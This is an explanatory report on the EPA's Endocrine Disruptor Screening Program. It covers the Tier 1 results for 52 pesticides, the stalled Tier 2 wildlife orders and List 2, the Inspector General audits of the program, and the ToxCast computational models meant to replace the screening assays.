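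The rule reduces false alarms, but it can also hide real effects. If a chemical poisons an animal and disturbs its hormones at the same dose, reviewers would discount the hormonal change. The risk of this depends largely on whether the laboratory also tested lower doses that were still high enough to affect hormones.

The EPA's review took three and a half years, compared with the two years companies had for the laboratory work. The agency evaluated the assays from January 2012 to October 2013, weighed the evidence until December 2014 and spent the first half of 2015 on revisions.

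Money does not seem to explain the pace. EPA expected to spend 677 staff hours and about $51,000 on each chemical, roughly 8 percent of the cost of the tests. Reviewing 52 chemicals would therefore take about 35,000 hours, or about three and a half years for five full-time employees. Either the agency assigned few people to the task, the work took far more hours than planned, or files waited between committees.

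### One chemical, from assays to recommendation

Cowles and Dix illustrated the method with the estrogen evidence on an unnamed "Chemical X". They did not give the verdict, but the evidence is detailed enough to show how a reviewer could use the assay results to reach a recommendation.

Chemical X gave an equivocal result for binding to the estrogen receptor and did not activate it. In the uterotrophic assay, the uterus did not grow. A chemical that imitated estrogen should have produced a clear response in at least one of these tests, so Chemical X is unlikely to imitate estrogen.

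There is stronger evidence that Chemical X changes hormone production. It was positive in the steroidogenesis assay. It did not inhibit aromatase, the enzyme that converts androgens into estrogens, so it probably affects another step in hormone production.

This change apparently had no effect in live young female rats. The laboratory found no differences on six measures, including the weight of the uterus and ovaries, the estrous cycle and the age at puberty. In fish, however, egg production fell by 44 percent at the middle concentration. The reviewers recorded no overt toxicity in the fish, so the rule on sick animals was no reason to set this result aside.

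Together, the results suggest that Chemical X may interfere with reproduction in fish by changing their hormone production. They give little reason to order another rat study. The matching Tier 2 test is the medaka extended one-generation reproduction test, which follows a small Japanese fish through breeding and into the next generation. If the EPA already had a good long-term fish study, it could decide to skip this test too.

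A skeptic could object that fish lay fewer eggs for many reasons and that the rest of the evidence is mostly negative. The EPA could answer that Tier 1 is supposed to tolerate some false alarms. Two competent reviewers might still disagree about Chemical X, so the agency needed committees to keep its judgments consistent.

### The June 2015 results

EPA sorted the 52 chemicals into three groups:

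- For 20 chemicals it found no evidence of potential interaction with any of the three hormone systems.
- For 14 it found potential interaction with at least one system but already had enough information to conclude that they posed no risk.
- For 18 it found potential interaction and recommended Tier 2 tests.

All 18 chemicals in the last group showed potential interaction with the thyroid system, 17 with the androgen system and 14 with the estrogen system, so at least 13 showed potential interaction with all three. That is a lot of overlap for a battery meant to distinguish between hormone systems. The pubertal assays may partly explain it, because each covers the thyroid as well as a sex hormone. General toxicity that did not meet the EPA's definition of "overt" could also have contributed.

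Congress had been most concerned about chemicals that act like estrogen, but Cowles and Dix reported that the List 1 chemicals had very little or no activity in the three estrogen receptor assays. The 14 estrogen findings must have come largely from other evidence, such as changes in hormone production or fish reproduction, so a program that tested only for activity at the receptor would have missed most of them.

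The recommended tests varied by chemical:

| Recommended Tier 2 tests | Chemicals |
|---|---|
| Medaka reproduction test | Carbaryl, dichlobenil, flutolanil, folpet, iprodione, metalaxyl, myclobutanil, o-phenylphenol, PCNB, propiconazole, tebuconazole |
| Larval amphibian test | Chlorothalonil, propargite |
| Comparative thyroid assay in mammals | Dimethoate |
| Comparative thyroid assay and larval amphibian test | DCPA, metribuzin |
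| Medaka test and a special study of androgen effects in adult males | Cypermethrin |
| Medaka test, larval amphibian test and comparative thyroid assay | Linuron |

Cowles and Dix reported 12 medaka tests, compared with 13 on the EPA's list, and six larval amphibian tests, compared with five.

Most of the recommendations concerned wildlife. The EPA recommended a new study related to human health for only five of the 18 chemicals. All 18 had shown signs of thyroid interaction, but the agency recommended a thyroid test of any kind for only six.

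The EPA's explanation for the group of 14 probably applies here too. Regulators base the limit for human exposure on the known harm that appears at the lowest dose, such as damage to the nerves or liver. If that dose is much lower than the one that causes hormonal effects in Tier 1, the limit already protects against both, and another hormone study would not change it. For wildlife, the EPA sometimes already had a long-term study that could replace Tier 2 testing.

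This reasoning is sensible, but it relies on the doses at which Tier 1 showed an effect. The battery has no rodent assay with exposure before birth, and a fetus might respond at a lower dose than a young rat. Many of these pesticides had also been tested in reproduction studies that cover pregnancy, which reduces this concern, but how much depends on whether those studies measured effects that hormones control.

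Hall, Campbell and Vergnes (2015) described the Tier 1 conclusions as preliminary in a law firm's summary, *EPA Releases Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Tier 1 Assessments*. They expected manufacturers to respond to the EPA directly, without a formal public comment period. As of March 2026, the EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Tier 1 Screening Determinations* still listed final decisions on which chemicals need Tier 2 tests as forthcoming.

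### Did the screen work as a filter?

Eighteen of the 52 chemicals, or 35 percent, were due to move from Tier 1 to Tier 2. Without the existing data that cleared another 14, the number would have been 32, or 62 percent.

A rate of 62 percent is high for chemicals that the EPA chose based on exposure rather than suspected hormonal effects. But the rate alone does not show how many flags were false alarms. Suppose the battery flags 90 percent of the chemicals that truly interact with the endocrine system. If it also flags 20 percent of the others, 32 flags imply about 31 interacting chemicals, and about 28 of the flags are correct. If it flags 50 percent of the others, 32 flags imply only 15 interacting chemicals, and fewer than half of the flags are correct.

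Only better tests on the same chemicals can distinguish these cases. The EPA knew this before it issued the first order. In a statement that the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness quoted to the agency, the EPA said the real proof of Tier 1 would be a comparison with Tier 2 results, and it committed to making that comparison for the first 50 to 100 chemicals. But the EPA was slow to order the Tier 2 tests this required.

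Even complete Tier 2 results for the 18 chemicals would reveal only Tier 1's false positives, not its false negatives, because the 20 chemicals that showed no sign of interaction would never enter Tier 2. To find false negatives, the EPA would have to run Tier 2 tests on a few of those 20 or compare their Tier 1 results with existing long-term studies.

The Tier 1 battery was more useful for choosing Tier 2 tests than for ruling out the need for them. EDSTAC's default of five Tier 2 studies per chemical would have required 90 studies for the 18 chemicals, but the EPA recommended 23. Existing studies accounted for much of the reduction, but the Tier 1 results also helped show whether a chemical needed a fish, frog or mammal test.

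The EPA argued in 2012 that screening first was the most cost-effective way to comply with the law. If 35 percent of screened chemicals go on to full testing, screening first saves money as long as the screen costs less than about 65 percent as much as the full tests. On EPA's price list, a set of five long studies in rats, medaka, frogs, quail and mysids costs about $1.9 million. The Tier 1 battery costs 45 percent of that, so screening first saves money at that rate.

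But pesticides used on food had usually been through the rat study already. Without it, the remaining four studies cost about $1.34 million, and the battery's share rises to 64 percent, almost exactly the break-even point. The two wildlife tests most often recommended by the EPA cost about $811,000 together. For a pesticide that needed no new mammal or bird study, ordering both tests at the outset would have cost less than running the battery to see whether they were needed.

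## Why Tier 2 testing and the second list stalled

Between June 2015 and early 2021, the EPA ordered none of the wildlife studies it had recommended after Tier 1, and it was still waiting for the results of the two human-health studies it had requested. It also sent no Tier 1 orders for List 2, a second list of 109 chemicals published in June 2013. The EPA Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, examined the standstill in 2021. Staff told its evaluators that earlier leaders had given the program too little support and direction. The agency and some of its former employees have also cited shortages of money, staff and laboratory capacity.

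### What a Tier 2 study involves

In a Tier 2 study, a laboratory exposes animals to a chemical during the life stages when hormones have much of their effect, and keeps them long enough to see whether they develop and breed normally. It tests several doses, with enough animals at each, because regulators need to know the dose at which harm begins.

The standard Tier 2 tests in EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Update* (2023), a presentation to an advisory committee on pesticides, are two alternative rat studies and one study each in medaka, frogs and birds. The mysid study that EDSTAC wanted is no longer on the list. In 2015 the agency also chose narrower studies for human health, aimed at the thyroid or at male reproduction. The 23 studies it recommended break down as follows:

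| Study | What the laboratory follows | Number recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Medaka extended one-generation reproduction test | Small Japanese fish, from breeding adults until their offspring breed | 13 |
| Larval amphibian growth and development assay | Frogs, from early development until after metamorphosis | 5 |
| Comparative thyroid assay | Thyroid effects in pregnant rats, their fetuses and their pups | 4 |
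| Special study | Androgen-related effects in adult males | 1 |
| Two-generation or extended one-generation rat study | Rats and their offspring, and in the first version the next litters too | 0 |
| Two-generation quail study | Japanese quail and their offspring | 0 |

The medaka test shows why Tier 2 takes longer. In the Tier 1 fish assay, a laboratory exposes adult minnows and counts their eggs. In the medaka test, the laboratory also raises the young under exposure and waits for them to mature and spawn. A chemical that does little to adult fish may still disturb the sexual development of their young, which a laboratory can detect only by letting the young grow up. The Tier 2 amphibian assay also runs longer than the Tier 1 tadpole assay, continuing until the tadpoles have become frogs.

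The comparative thyroid assay covers exposure before birth, which no Tier 1 rodent assay does, and can show whether a fetus or newborn pup is more sensitive than its mother.

The medaka and amphibian tests take longer than the Tier 1 fish and tadpole assays and together cost nearly three times as much.

### What happened to the 18 pesticides

Of the 23 studies, 18 concerned wildlife and five concerned human health. The wildlife studies covered 17 pesticides, because linuron needed both a fish and an amphibian test. Dimethoate was the only one of the 18 pesticides that needed a human-health study but no wildlife study. In its 2021 reply to the Inspector General, the EPA named DCPA instead, although its own web page lists an amphibian test for DCPA.

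At first the EPA seemed ready to proceed. On July 24, 2015, less than a month after the results came out, its *Status of EDSP Orders/DCIs* (2015) recorded that the maker of DCPA had satisfied its Tier 1 order and that "Tier 2 data" were now required. The EPA had recommended 18 wildlife studies before finalizing the guidelines for the medaka, amphibian and quail tests involved. It published those guidelines in August 2015, according to the EPA timeline, so missing protocols were no longer a reason to hold back the wildlife orders.

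The agency ordered no wildlife studies in the next five and a half years. On the human-health side, it decided that three of the five pesticides no longer needed a study. It still wanted data on the other two, but as of mid-2021 the manufacturers had not submitted any.

The EPA Office of Inspector General wrote in the main text of its report that the EPA had issued test orders for those two pesticides, but wrote in a summary table that the agency had issued no Tier 2 test orders at all. It did not explain the difference. The EPA may have requested the studies through data call-ins, which are similar demands it can make under the pesticide law, and the evaluators may have counted these as orders only in the text. They also used "orders" loosely elsewhere, counting 52 for Tier 1, one per screened chemical, when the EPA had sent 762. Either way, the EPA had ordered no wildlife studies and had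 received no human-health data.

In October 2023 the EPA completed its review of potential human endocrine effects for all 52 List 1 chemicals, according to an agency presentation. It had enough data to assess wildlife effects for 35 of them and still recommended more testing for the other 17, which it left to "future EDSP updates". The agency's published position on wildlife had not changed since 2015, when 17 of the 52 chemicals also needed wildlife tests, and it had no new Tier 2 wildlife data to present.

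The conclusions about human health meant that none of the five pesticides needed further human-health testing. The EPA can drop a study, as it did for some chemicals in 2015, if the exposure limit is already strict enough to cover any hormonal effect. But the limit does not show whether the Tier 1 screen was right to flag the chemical, which the study could have helped check.

The EPA explained why it was waiting on the wildlife tests in the 2023 Federal Register notice. Its resources were limited, and the law requires it to screen only for effects in humans. Scientists also understand the human endocrine system better than those of most birds, fish and amphibians. Finally, the agency was already taking steps to reduce wildlife's exposure to pesticides under the Endangered Species Act, and lower exposure also reduces endocrine disruption.

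The legal argument is sound, and the exposure argument has some merit. But the EPA had included wildlife in 1998 because the evidence of harm to wildlife was already strong. The argument about scientific understanding is also a weak reason to delay these studies. The agency had already validated the medaka and amphibian tests and decided which pesticides needed them, so the remaining step was to get the data.

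The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA employees and appointees, raised a related objection in its *EPN Comments on EPA's White Paper* (2024). It broadly supported putting human health first, but pointed out that the List 1 chemicals had been through all 11 Tier 1 assays, while the pesticides next in line for testing had only shown activity in automated cell tests. It asked the EPA for a timeline for finishing the List 1 wildlife assessments. As of July 2026, the EPA still stated on its web page about the Tier 1 results that it "plans to require" Tier 2 testing.

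### The second look at 17 pesticides

The EPA spent some of the time between 2015 and 2021 re-evaluating data it had already judged. The Office of Chemical Safety and Pollution Prevention, which is responsible for the program, had followed the 2011 weight-of-evidence guidance in making its 2015 recommendations. Its leaders later set that guidance aside and had the Tier 1 results re-evaluated by a different method. In a draft of the re-evaluation, the office proposed that no further wildlife studies were needed. The re-evaluation was still unfinished in June 2021, when the EPA Office of Inspector General completed its own evaluation.

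The Inspector General saw an appearance of bias in both the timing of the change and the selection of chemicals. The office changed its criteria after it had seen the data and after its own scientists had recommended the tests. It then applied the new method only to the 17 pesticides flagged for wildlife testing, not to the other 35 chemicals. The public had been able to comment on a draft of the 2011 guidance, but an EPA manager told the evaluators that the new method had been through neither public comment nor review by the Scientific Advisory Panel.

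The timing matters because anyone who already knows the results can choose criteria that produce a preferred answer, even without meaning to. The Inspector General warned about this in 2011 and urged the EPA to settle its criteria before the Tier 1 data arrived. The agency did so about a month before the data came in, but the re-evaluation lacked that protection because the results were already known.

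The selection is the more serious problem, because reviewing only the flagged chemicals can reduce the number of flags but never add any. Suppose the 2015 review wrongly flagged four of the 17 pesticides and wrongly cleared four of the other 35 chemicals. A perfect second review of the 17 would remove the four false alarms and find none of the four misses. A real second review would also make mistakes. If Tier 1 catches 90 percent of the harmful chemicals and the second review upholds 90 percent of those correct flags, the two together catch only 81 percent. Reviewing only the flagged chemicals therefore makes the screening less sensitive, contrary to EDSTAC's choice of a sensitive screen.

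The draft dropped the recommended tests for all 17 flagged chemicals, which suggests that the new method set a much higher bar for testing. There was a case for reviewing only the flagged chemicals again, since testing them would be expensive and kill animals, and a careful agency might want to check the recommendations before acting on them. New long-term studies could also have made some of the tests unnecessary. But Tier 2 was itself designed to check Tier 1 results, and new data on a few pesticides would not explain dropping the tests for all 17.

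The Inspector General reported no scientific reason for the change of method, and the EPA gave none in its reply, although it agreed to publish any re-evaluation for comment. The Scientific Advisory Panel's 2013 advice on sick animals cannot be the reason, because the reviewers had already applied it in 2015. The EPA did not adopt the draft's conclusion, since it still recommended testing for 17 chemicals in October 2023. The re-evaluation therefore delayed the wildlife tests without changing the agency's position on them.

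### Why List 2 received no orders

List 2 began with the House Appropriations Committee. In its report on the EPA's budget for fiscal year 2010, the committee told the agency to publish a second list of at least 100 chemicals, including drinking water contaminants, within a year and to issue 25 test orders a year for them. A committee report is not a law, so the EPA faced political pressure but no enforceable duty to meet these numbers, although the Inspector General described the request as a direction from Congress.

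The EPA published a draft list of 134 chemicals in November 2010, a few weeks after the deadline, and received comments from about 60 organizations and individuals. The final version, *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program; Final Second List of Chemicals and Substances* (2013), came out in June 2013, more than two and a half years late. The agency had removed 21 chemicals because it could not identify a manufacturer, importer or registrant to do the testing, and four because their chemical properties made them unsuitable for the assays. Of the 109 that remained, 41 were pesticides and 68 came from the agency's work on drinking water. In May 2014 it removed two more, hydrazine and the refrigerant HCFC-22, while it considered whether they were suitable for testing.

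As with List 1, the EPA gave no weight to evidence that a chemical might affect hormones. Some commenters asked it to add chemicals with known or suspected effects, such as triclosan and bisphenol A. The House committee had also mentioned bisphenol A. The agency left these chemicals off because they were not on the existing lists of pesticides and drinking water contaminants it was choosing from, but said it might include them later.

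The notice contained no schedule for the test orders. It also showed that the EPA lacked the clearance it needed to order hormone tests for pesticides in registration review as a whole, the re-examination due every 15 years. A federal agency generally needs clearance from the White House budget office before it can demand the same information from ten or more parties. The EPA wanted to eventually combine hormone screening with registration review, so that companies would submit hormone data with their other data. In the meantime it used a fixed list, drawn from pesticides scheduled for review in 2007 and 2008.

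List 2 was therefore a stopgap from the start. The EPA already preferred to collect data on pesticides through registration review, and the law allowed but did not require testing of the 68 drinking water chemicals. The agency was also moving to automated cell tests and computer models, which it hoped would replace much of the Tier 1 battery. In their June 2015 presentation, Cowles and Dix warned that screening all 10,000 chemicals at the current pace could take decades. Officials who expected faster and cheaper tests within a few years had little reason to order the old battery for another hundred chemicals.

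The 2023 Federal Register notice supports this explanation. In it, the EPA listed its focus on rapid screening methods as one reason it had not completed its work under section 408(p). The strategy was weak because the agency let the old program stop before the new methods could replace it. By June 2015 it had a model that could replace three estrogen assays, but none of its new methods could replace the pubertal assays or the fish and tadpole tests.

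List 1 averaged about four test orders for each active ingredient. At that rate, the 41 pesticides on List 2 would have needed about 164 orders, which would have taken six and a half years at the committee's modest pace of 25 orders a year. If the agency had started when it published the list, it would have finished ordering those tests around the end of 2019, but as of February 2021 it had not ordered any of them.

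### Two audits, ten years apart

The EPA Office of Inspector General warned of management problems in *EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Should Establish Management Controls* (May 2011), while laboratories were still running the Tier 1 assays for List 1. By then the program had not determined whether any chemical was an endocrine disruptor. It had no management plan, measures of its results or annual reviews.

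The EPA resisted some of the six recommendations at first. It did not agree to define the full set of chemicals that the program covered, because it considered the scope clear from the law. When the audit came out, the Inspector General counted four recommendations as unresolved. The agency then revised its plans, and EPA Office of Inspector General's *Acceptance of Corrective Action Plan for OIG Report* (2012) approved the revised plans for two of the four. The 2021 evaluation, the EPA timeline and the account in *Failure to Launch* show what became of all six:

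| Recommendation in 2011 | What the EPA did | Position in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Define the set of chemicals to screen | Published it in November 2012 | In place, with about 10,000 chemicals |
| Publish a method for ranking them | Issued a work plan based on automated methods in September 2011 | EPA was reconsidering the order of testing |
| Set criteria for judging the data | Finished the Tier 1 guidance in September 2011 | Leaders had set it aside for 17 pesticides |
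| Measure the program's results | Put measures in its 2014 management plan | No documented measures after that plan |
| Publish a management plan | Issued one in June 2012 and an update in February 2014 | A 2018 draft remained unfinished |
| Review progress every year | Agreed to do so | Staff could not produce any past reviews |

The EPA did much of what it had promised in the first three years, then stopped maintaining the parts that needed regular attention. The 2014 management plan covered the years to 2019, so the program still had a plan on paper for most of this period. Staff gave their leaders a draft of the next plan in 2019, but the leaders never approved it.

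These management lapses probably mattered mainly because they made inaction easy. If EPA had set a target for Tier 2 orders and reviewed progress annually, someone would have had to explain each time why it had still issued none. Outside pressure was also weak, because Congress had set no deadline for testing.

In 2021 the Inspector General made ten recommendations, several of which repeated those of 2011. Two of them said that the EPA should either issue the test orders for the 18 pesticides and for List 2 or publish an explanation of why it no longer needed the data. The agency agreed to decide on the 18 pesticides by the end of 2023 and to start issuing any necessary orders by September 2024. For List 2, it promised an action plan by September 2024 and orders, where appropriate, by September 2025. In an August 2021 letter to the Environmental Protection Network, the EPA said the recommendations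 closely aligned with its own vision for the program.

The October 2023 papers met the first of these dates for human health but left the wildlife decision open.

### Money, staff and instructions from above

In fiscal year 2021, the program had an allocation of $7.5 million and about four full-time positions. Budget staff told the EPA Office of Inspector General that the money could support at least seven positions. Several staff members and managers thought the program had too few people to make measurable progress.

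The evaluators also asked why nobody had made the decisions on testing. One staff member answered that previous leaders had told staff to treat the program as if it had been cut from the EPA's budget, although Congress had funded it. Elsewhere in their report, the evaluators wrote that some staff had received such instructions, but they did not say how many. They based this account on interviews and did not cite a written order.

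The agency's new leaders largely accepted it. Their 2021 reply acknowledged "efforts from previous OCSPP leadership to not fully implement the EDSP and its funding" (OCSPP is the agency's chemical safety office). In January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, EPA (2025) added in a statement on a legal settlement that staff had received "minimal support and direction" from leaders in the last administration, meaning the first Trump administration (2017 to 2021). It also said that presidents' budget proposals had repeatedly sought to eliminate the program's funding.

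Officials have an interest in blaming their predecessors, but this account fits what staff told the Inspector General. It also explains how a program could have a budget and still do little. A president can propose to end a program, but Congress decides whether to fund it. If managers act on the proposal instead of the appropriation, a program that still has funding loses direction.

But those instructions cannot explain the whole delay. The EPA published List 2 three and a half years before the Trump administration took office and issued no orders for it in that time. It published the wildlife guidelines about 17 months before the change of administration and did not order the medaka and amphibian tests in that time either. The wildlife tests still did not go ahead after 2021, under leaders who said they wanted to revive the program.

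Divided responsibility within the EPA may have contributed to the delay. Until October 2020, the Office of Pesticide Programs shared responsibility for the program with a separate office for science coordination and policy. Scientists in the pesticide office's own divisions recommended the Tier 2 tests, but its management did not act on the recommendation. The EPA then gave the pesticide office sole responsibility and presented the reorganization as a way to make managers accountable.

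The agency rejected the finding that it had made no meaningful progress. In its 2021 reply, it listed work outside the two tiers: automated receptor data on about 500 pesticides, some human-health Tier 2 data on hundreds of food-use pesticides, and risk assessments based on hormone-related effects for more than 100. This work is relevant to whether the EPA was protecting people from endocrine disruptors, but not to the wildlife orders or to most of List 2, which consisted of drinking water chemicals.

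### Too little capacity or no decision?

The argument that the EPA lacked capacity is strongest for List 2. At the agency's estimate of 677 staff hours per chemical, reviewing Tier 1 results for 109 chemicals would take about 74,000 hours, or 37 years of full-time work for one person. Four people could do it in a little over nine years if they did nothing else. Scientists from other parts of the pesticide office had reviewed most of the List 1 data, so the real capacity was larger than four people, but they also had their regular pesticide reviews to do.

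The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, similarly wrote that choosing chemicals, demanding data and reviewing the results had been "overwhelming the resources" of the program. The EPA has also said that a sudden demand for tests on hundreds of pesticides could exceed laboratory capacity.

Neither argument works well for the 18 pesticides. The EPA had recommended only 23 studies, and companies would have paid for them. List 1's figure of 677 hours works out to about 62 hours of review per Tier 1 assay. Even if a Tier 2 study took five times as long to review, all 23 would take about 7,100 hours, or three and a half years of one person's time. The results would have arrived over several years, so the agency could have spread out the work. The budget also allowed for three more people than the program employed.

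The re-evaluation is further evidence that a staff shortage alone does not explain the delay. The office had time to develop a new method and apply it to 17 pesticides, time it could have spent preparing the orders. It also requested human-health data on two of the 18. Its leaders seem to have been unwilling either to order the wildlife tests or to announce that they had decided against them.

The two causes reinforced each other. Leaders who do not fill positions create a staff shortage, and a program with four people cannot easily press its leaders for a decision. Even with better leadership, the program would have needed more reviewers or cheaper tests for List 2. But from the beginning, the EPA could have taken either option the Inspector General offered in 2021, which were to order the tests or publish its reasons for not ordering them. For the 17 pesticides, publishing the reasons would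 have required little more than finishing the draft and opening it to comment.

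## Automated cell assays as a faster first tier

While test orders for List 2 were pending, the EPA was building a replacement for the Tier 1 battery. By June 2015 the agency had hormone data on 1,812 chemicals, about 35 times as many as it had put through the Tier 1 battery, though the data covered only one part of the estrogen system.

The new data came from high-throughput assays, which are automated cell or molecular tests that can quickly screen many chemicals. Drug companies developed the technique to search for new medicines. A robot puts chemicals into a plastic plate with up to 1,536 wells that hold living cells or proteins, and a detector records a change such as a glow. The EPA runs such tests in a program called ToxCast, short for Toxicity Forecaster. ToxCast is part of a larger federal partnership, which EPA (2015) said was inspired by a 2007 National Research Council report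 on the future of toxicity testing.

The EPA's plan to bring these methods into endocrine screening, known as EDSP21, dates from September 2011, when companies were still running the Tier 1 assays for List 1. The EPA aimed to use automated tests to rank chemicals at first, and eventually to replace the whole battery.

### Eighteen assays for one receptor

The estrogen receptor model was the first product of this plan. It combines 18 ToxCast assays that measure the receptor's activity at stages from first contact with a chemical to cell growth (Judson, Magpantay and colleagues, 2015, *Integrated Model of Chemical Perturbations of a Biological Pathway*).

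| Step | Assays | What the laboratory detects |
|---|---|---|
| The chemical binds to the receptor | 3 | Loss of radioactive estrogen from cow, human or mouse receptors |
| Two receptors pair up | 6 | A glow when two halves of a marker protein join (three kinds of pair, at 8 and 24 hours) |
| The pair attaches to DNA | 2 | Glowing receptors on the DNA, at 2 and 8 hours |
| The cell copies a gene into RNA | 2 | The amount of RNA |
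| The cell makes the protein | 2 | Light from a reaction that the new protein drives |
| Cells multiply | 1 | Growth of human breast cancer cells |
| The chemical blocks estrogen | 2 | Loss of the light that estrogen would normally cause |

The assays overlap deliberately because any one of them can give a false signal. A chemical that damages proteins may look as if it binds to the receptor. A naturally fluorescent chemical may set off every test that measures fluorescence, and one that poisons cells can disturb almost any cell test. Such false signals tend to affect assays that share a technology, whereas a real estrogen should set off assays of every kind.

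False signals are common. Fifty-eight percent of the 1,812 chemicals were active in at least one of the 18 assays, far more than are likely to act on the estrogen receptor.

### From 18 curves to one score

For each chemical, the researchers fitted a curve to the results of each assay and read off the response at 45 standard concentrations, up to 100 micromolar. They then looked for the causes that would best explain the 18 responses at each concentration. The predicted response of assay *i* is a simple sum:

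*A*ᵢ = Σⱼ *F*ᵢⱼ *R*ⱼ

Here *R*ⱼ is the activity of cause *j*, and *F*ᵢⱼ is 1 if that cause affects assay *i* and 0 otherwise. Two of the causes are real effects of the chemical on the estrogen receptor, either switching it on or blocking it. The others are "pseudo-receptors", which stand for interference with a single assay or a group of related assays.

A computer chooses the values of *R* that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and measured responses and a penalty for using many causes at once. The penalty is necessary because the model has 26 possible causes and only 18 measurements, so different combinations can fit equally well. It rests on the reasonable assumption that a chemical rarely interferes in several unrelated ways. The strength of the penalty is a matter of judgment, and changing it changes how many chemicals fall in each range of scores.

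For example, alpha-cyclodextrin, a ring-shaped sugar molecule, was strongly active only in the three binding assays. If it were switching on the receptor, the other 13 assays for that effect should have responded too. Interference with the binding assays explains the pattern much better, and Judson and colleagues thought the chemical was probably capturing the radioactive estrogen.

The final score is the average activity of the switched-on receptor across all the concentrations. The researchers scaled it so that ethinylestradiol, a potent synthetic estrogen, scores 1 and a chemical with no activity scores 0.

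The researchers also checked for poisoned cells, using 35 ToxCast assays that detect cell death or loss. They compared the concentration at which a chemical acted on the estrogen assays with the concentration at which it harmed cells, and trusted a result more if the harmful concentration was at least about six times higher. After they applied this check and required a strong response, 72 chemicals still had a score above 0.1 for activating or blocking the receptor.

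The check also removed some known weak estrogens, including a form of nonylphenol, an industrial chemical. Judson and colleagues argued that the general toxicity of these chemicals is more worrying than their estrogenic activity. The EPA had made a similar choice, with the same risk of missing a real effect, when it discounted hormonal changes in sick animals.

### One chemical through the model

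Bisphenol A, an ingredient of some plastics, is a known weak estrogen. At low concentrations, only the gene-activity assays responded, so the model attributed the signal to interference with that group. At higher concentrations, other kinds of assays also responded, so the estimated interference fell and the estimated receptor activity rose. Bisphenol A also showed some activity in one of the two blocking assays, which fits earlier evidence that it can both activate and block the receptor.

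Bisphenol A's final score was 0.45. The score roughly follows the logarithm of the concentration, so this does not mean that bisphenol A is 45 percent as potent as ethinylestradiol. If ethinylestradiol reaches half its full effect at 0.1 nanomolar, a millionth of the highest concentration tested, a score of 0.45 would mean that bisphenol A needs about 2,000 times the concentration for the same effect.

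The EPA treated scores of 0.1 or more as positive and lower scores above zero as inconclusive. A score of 0.1 corresponds to half the full effect at about 100 micromolar, a concentration that most environmental chemicals are unlikely to reach in the body.

Bisphenol A was therefore clearly positive, and most rodent studies were also positive. But the EPA had left it off List 2, and the score did not lead the agency to add it.

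### How well the scores matched other tests

Validating even a simple assay in several laboratories takes seven to ten years, according to Browne, Judson and colleagues (2015) in *Screening Chemicals for Estrogen Receptor Bioactivity Using a Computational Model*. To save time, they compared the model's scores with results for chemicals that other researchers had already tested.

The researchers began with 40 reference chemicals whose effects on the estrogen receptor were well established in cell and binding tests. *A Curated Database of Rodent Uterotrophic Bioactivity* calls this comparison circular because it checks cell assays against other cell assays. The researchers therefore also searched more than 1,000 articles for uterotrophic studies in rats and mice. They found 442 studies, covering 103 chemicals, that followed the EPA's guideline closely enough. For 43 of these chemicals, at least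 two studies supported a clear conclusion.

The table counts inconclusive scores as positive.

| Compared with | Chemicals | Accuracy | Active chemicals missed | Inactive chemicals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference chemicals from cell and binding tests | 40 | 93% | 2 | 1 |
| Reference chemicals from animal studies | 43 | 86% | 1 | 5 |
| All chemicals with a suitable animal study | 103 | 81% | 5 | 15 |
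| List 1 chemicals with Tier 1 results | 49 | 84% | 0 | 8 |

The paper originally gave 84 percent for the 103 chemicals. In *Correction to Screening Chemicals for Estrogen Receptor Bioactivity Using a Computational Model* (2017), the researchers lowered this to 81 percent because they had rounded the scores inconsistently. They also explained that "positive" in these comparisons meant a score of at least 0.0501, since they had rounded such scores up to 0.1.

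Some of the errors have plausible explanations. The two chemicals missed in the first comparison, dicofol and a phthalate, are very weak estrogens that may act only above the concentrations tested. The one missed in the second, a silicone compound, evaporates easily, so the cells may have received less of it than intended. Four of the five false alarms in that comparison had scores below 0.1.

The model's 84 percent accuracy in the List 1 comparison is much weaker evidence than it appears. None of the 49 chemicals was clearly positive in the three older estrogen tests, so a model that scored every chemical zero would have been 100 percent accurate.

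The animal tests were also an imperfect standard. Among chemicals with more than one suitable uterotrophic study, 26 percent had contradictory results, so no model could match all of them. In one study, injecting young rats with 4 milligrams of bisphenol A per kilogram a day made the uterus grow, but in another study, 1,000 milligrams did not.

In December 2014, the Scientific Advisory Panel reviewed the model and fully endorsed using it in place of the two older receptor tests, but could not agree on whether it should also replace the uterotrophic assay. The EPA responded by citing the paper by Browne and colleagues, and in June 2015 it announced that the model could replace all three tests.

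The paper's lead author worked in the EPA office that ran the program, so the paper was not an independent answer to the panel. Still, it made a good case that the uterotrophic assay would add little. The cell assays and the uterotrophic assay both have trouble with chemicals that the liver makes more active. The female pubertal assay can help catch these, and the EPA planned to keep it for the time being.

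### Four assays replaced, seven left

A second model covers the androgen receptor. *Development and Validation of a Computational Model for Androgen Receptor Activity* (2017) describes how the model combines 11 automated assays in much the same way as the first, following several steps of receptor action and separating real activity from interference. The EPA accepts the model in place of the androgen receptor binding assay, but not in place of the Hershberger assay in live rats.

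In 2015 the EPA hoped to replace all 11 Tier 1 assays. The table compares that plan with what the agency reported in the Federal Register in October 2023.

| Tier 1 assay | Models planned in 2015 | Position in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Estrogen receptor binding | Estrogen | Replaceable |
| Estrogen receptor activation | Estrogen | Replaceable |
| Uterotrophic | Estrogen | Replaceable |
| Androgen receptor binding | Androgen | Replaceable |
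| Hershberger | Androgen | No validated replacement |
| Steroidogenesis | Hormone production | No validated replacement |
| Aromatase | Hormone production | No validated replacement |
| Female pubertal | Estrogen, hormone production, thyroid | No validated replacement |
| Male pubertal | Androgen, hormone production, thyroid | No validated replacement |
| Fish short-term reproduction | Estrogen, androgen, hormone production | No validated replacement |
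| Amphibian metamorphosis | Thyroid | No validated replacement |

The models replaced four of the 11 assays. At the EPA's current prices, those four cost about $162,000 and the other seven about $696,000, so a company would still pay 81 percent of the cost of the full battery. Five of the six live-animal assays remain, including the slow and expensive pubertal studies, so a company could still need most of the two years that the EPA had allowed for the full battery.

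None of the three assays that cover the thyroid has been replaced. The European Union's 2018 *Guidance for the identification of endocrine disruptors* included the ToxCast estrogen model in its testing strategy but noted that comparable cell-level tests for the thyroid were not yet available. In 2023, the EPA said that work on replacements for the remaining assays was ongoing. One difficulty is that chemicals can disturb thyroid hormones without binding to a receptor, so a model of a single receptor would miss many such chemicals.

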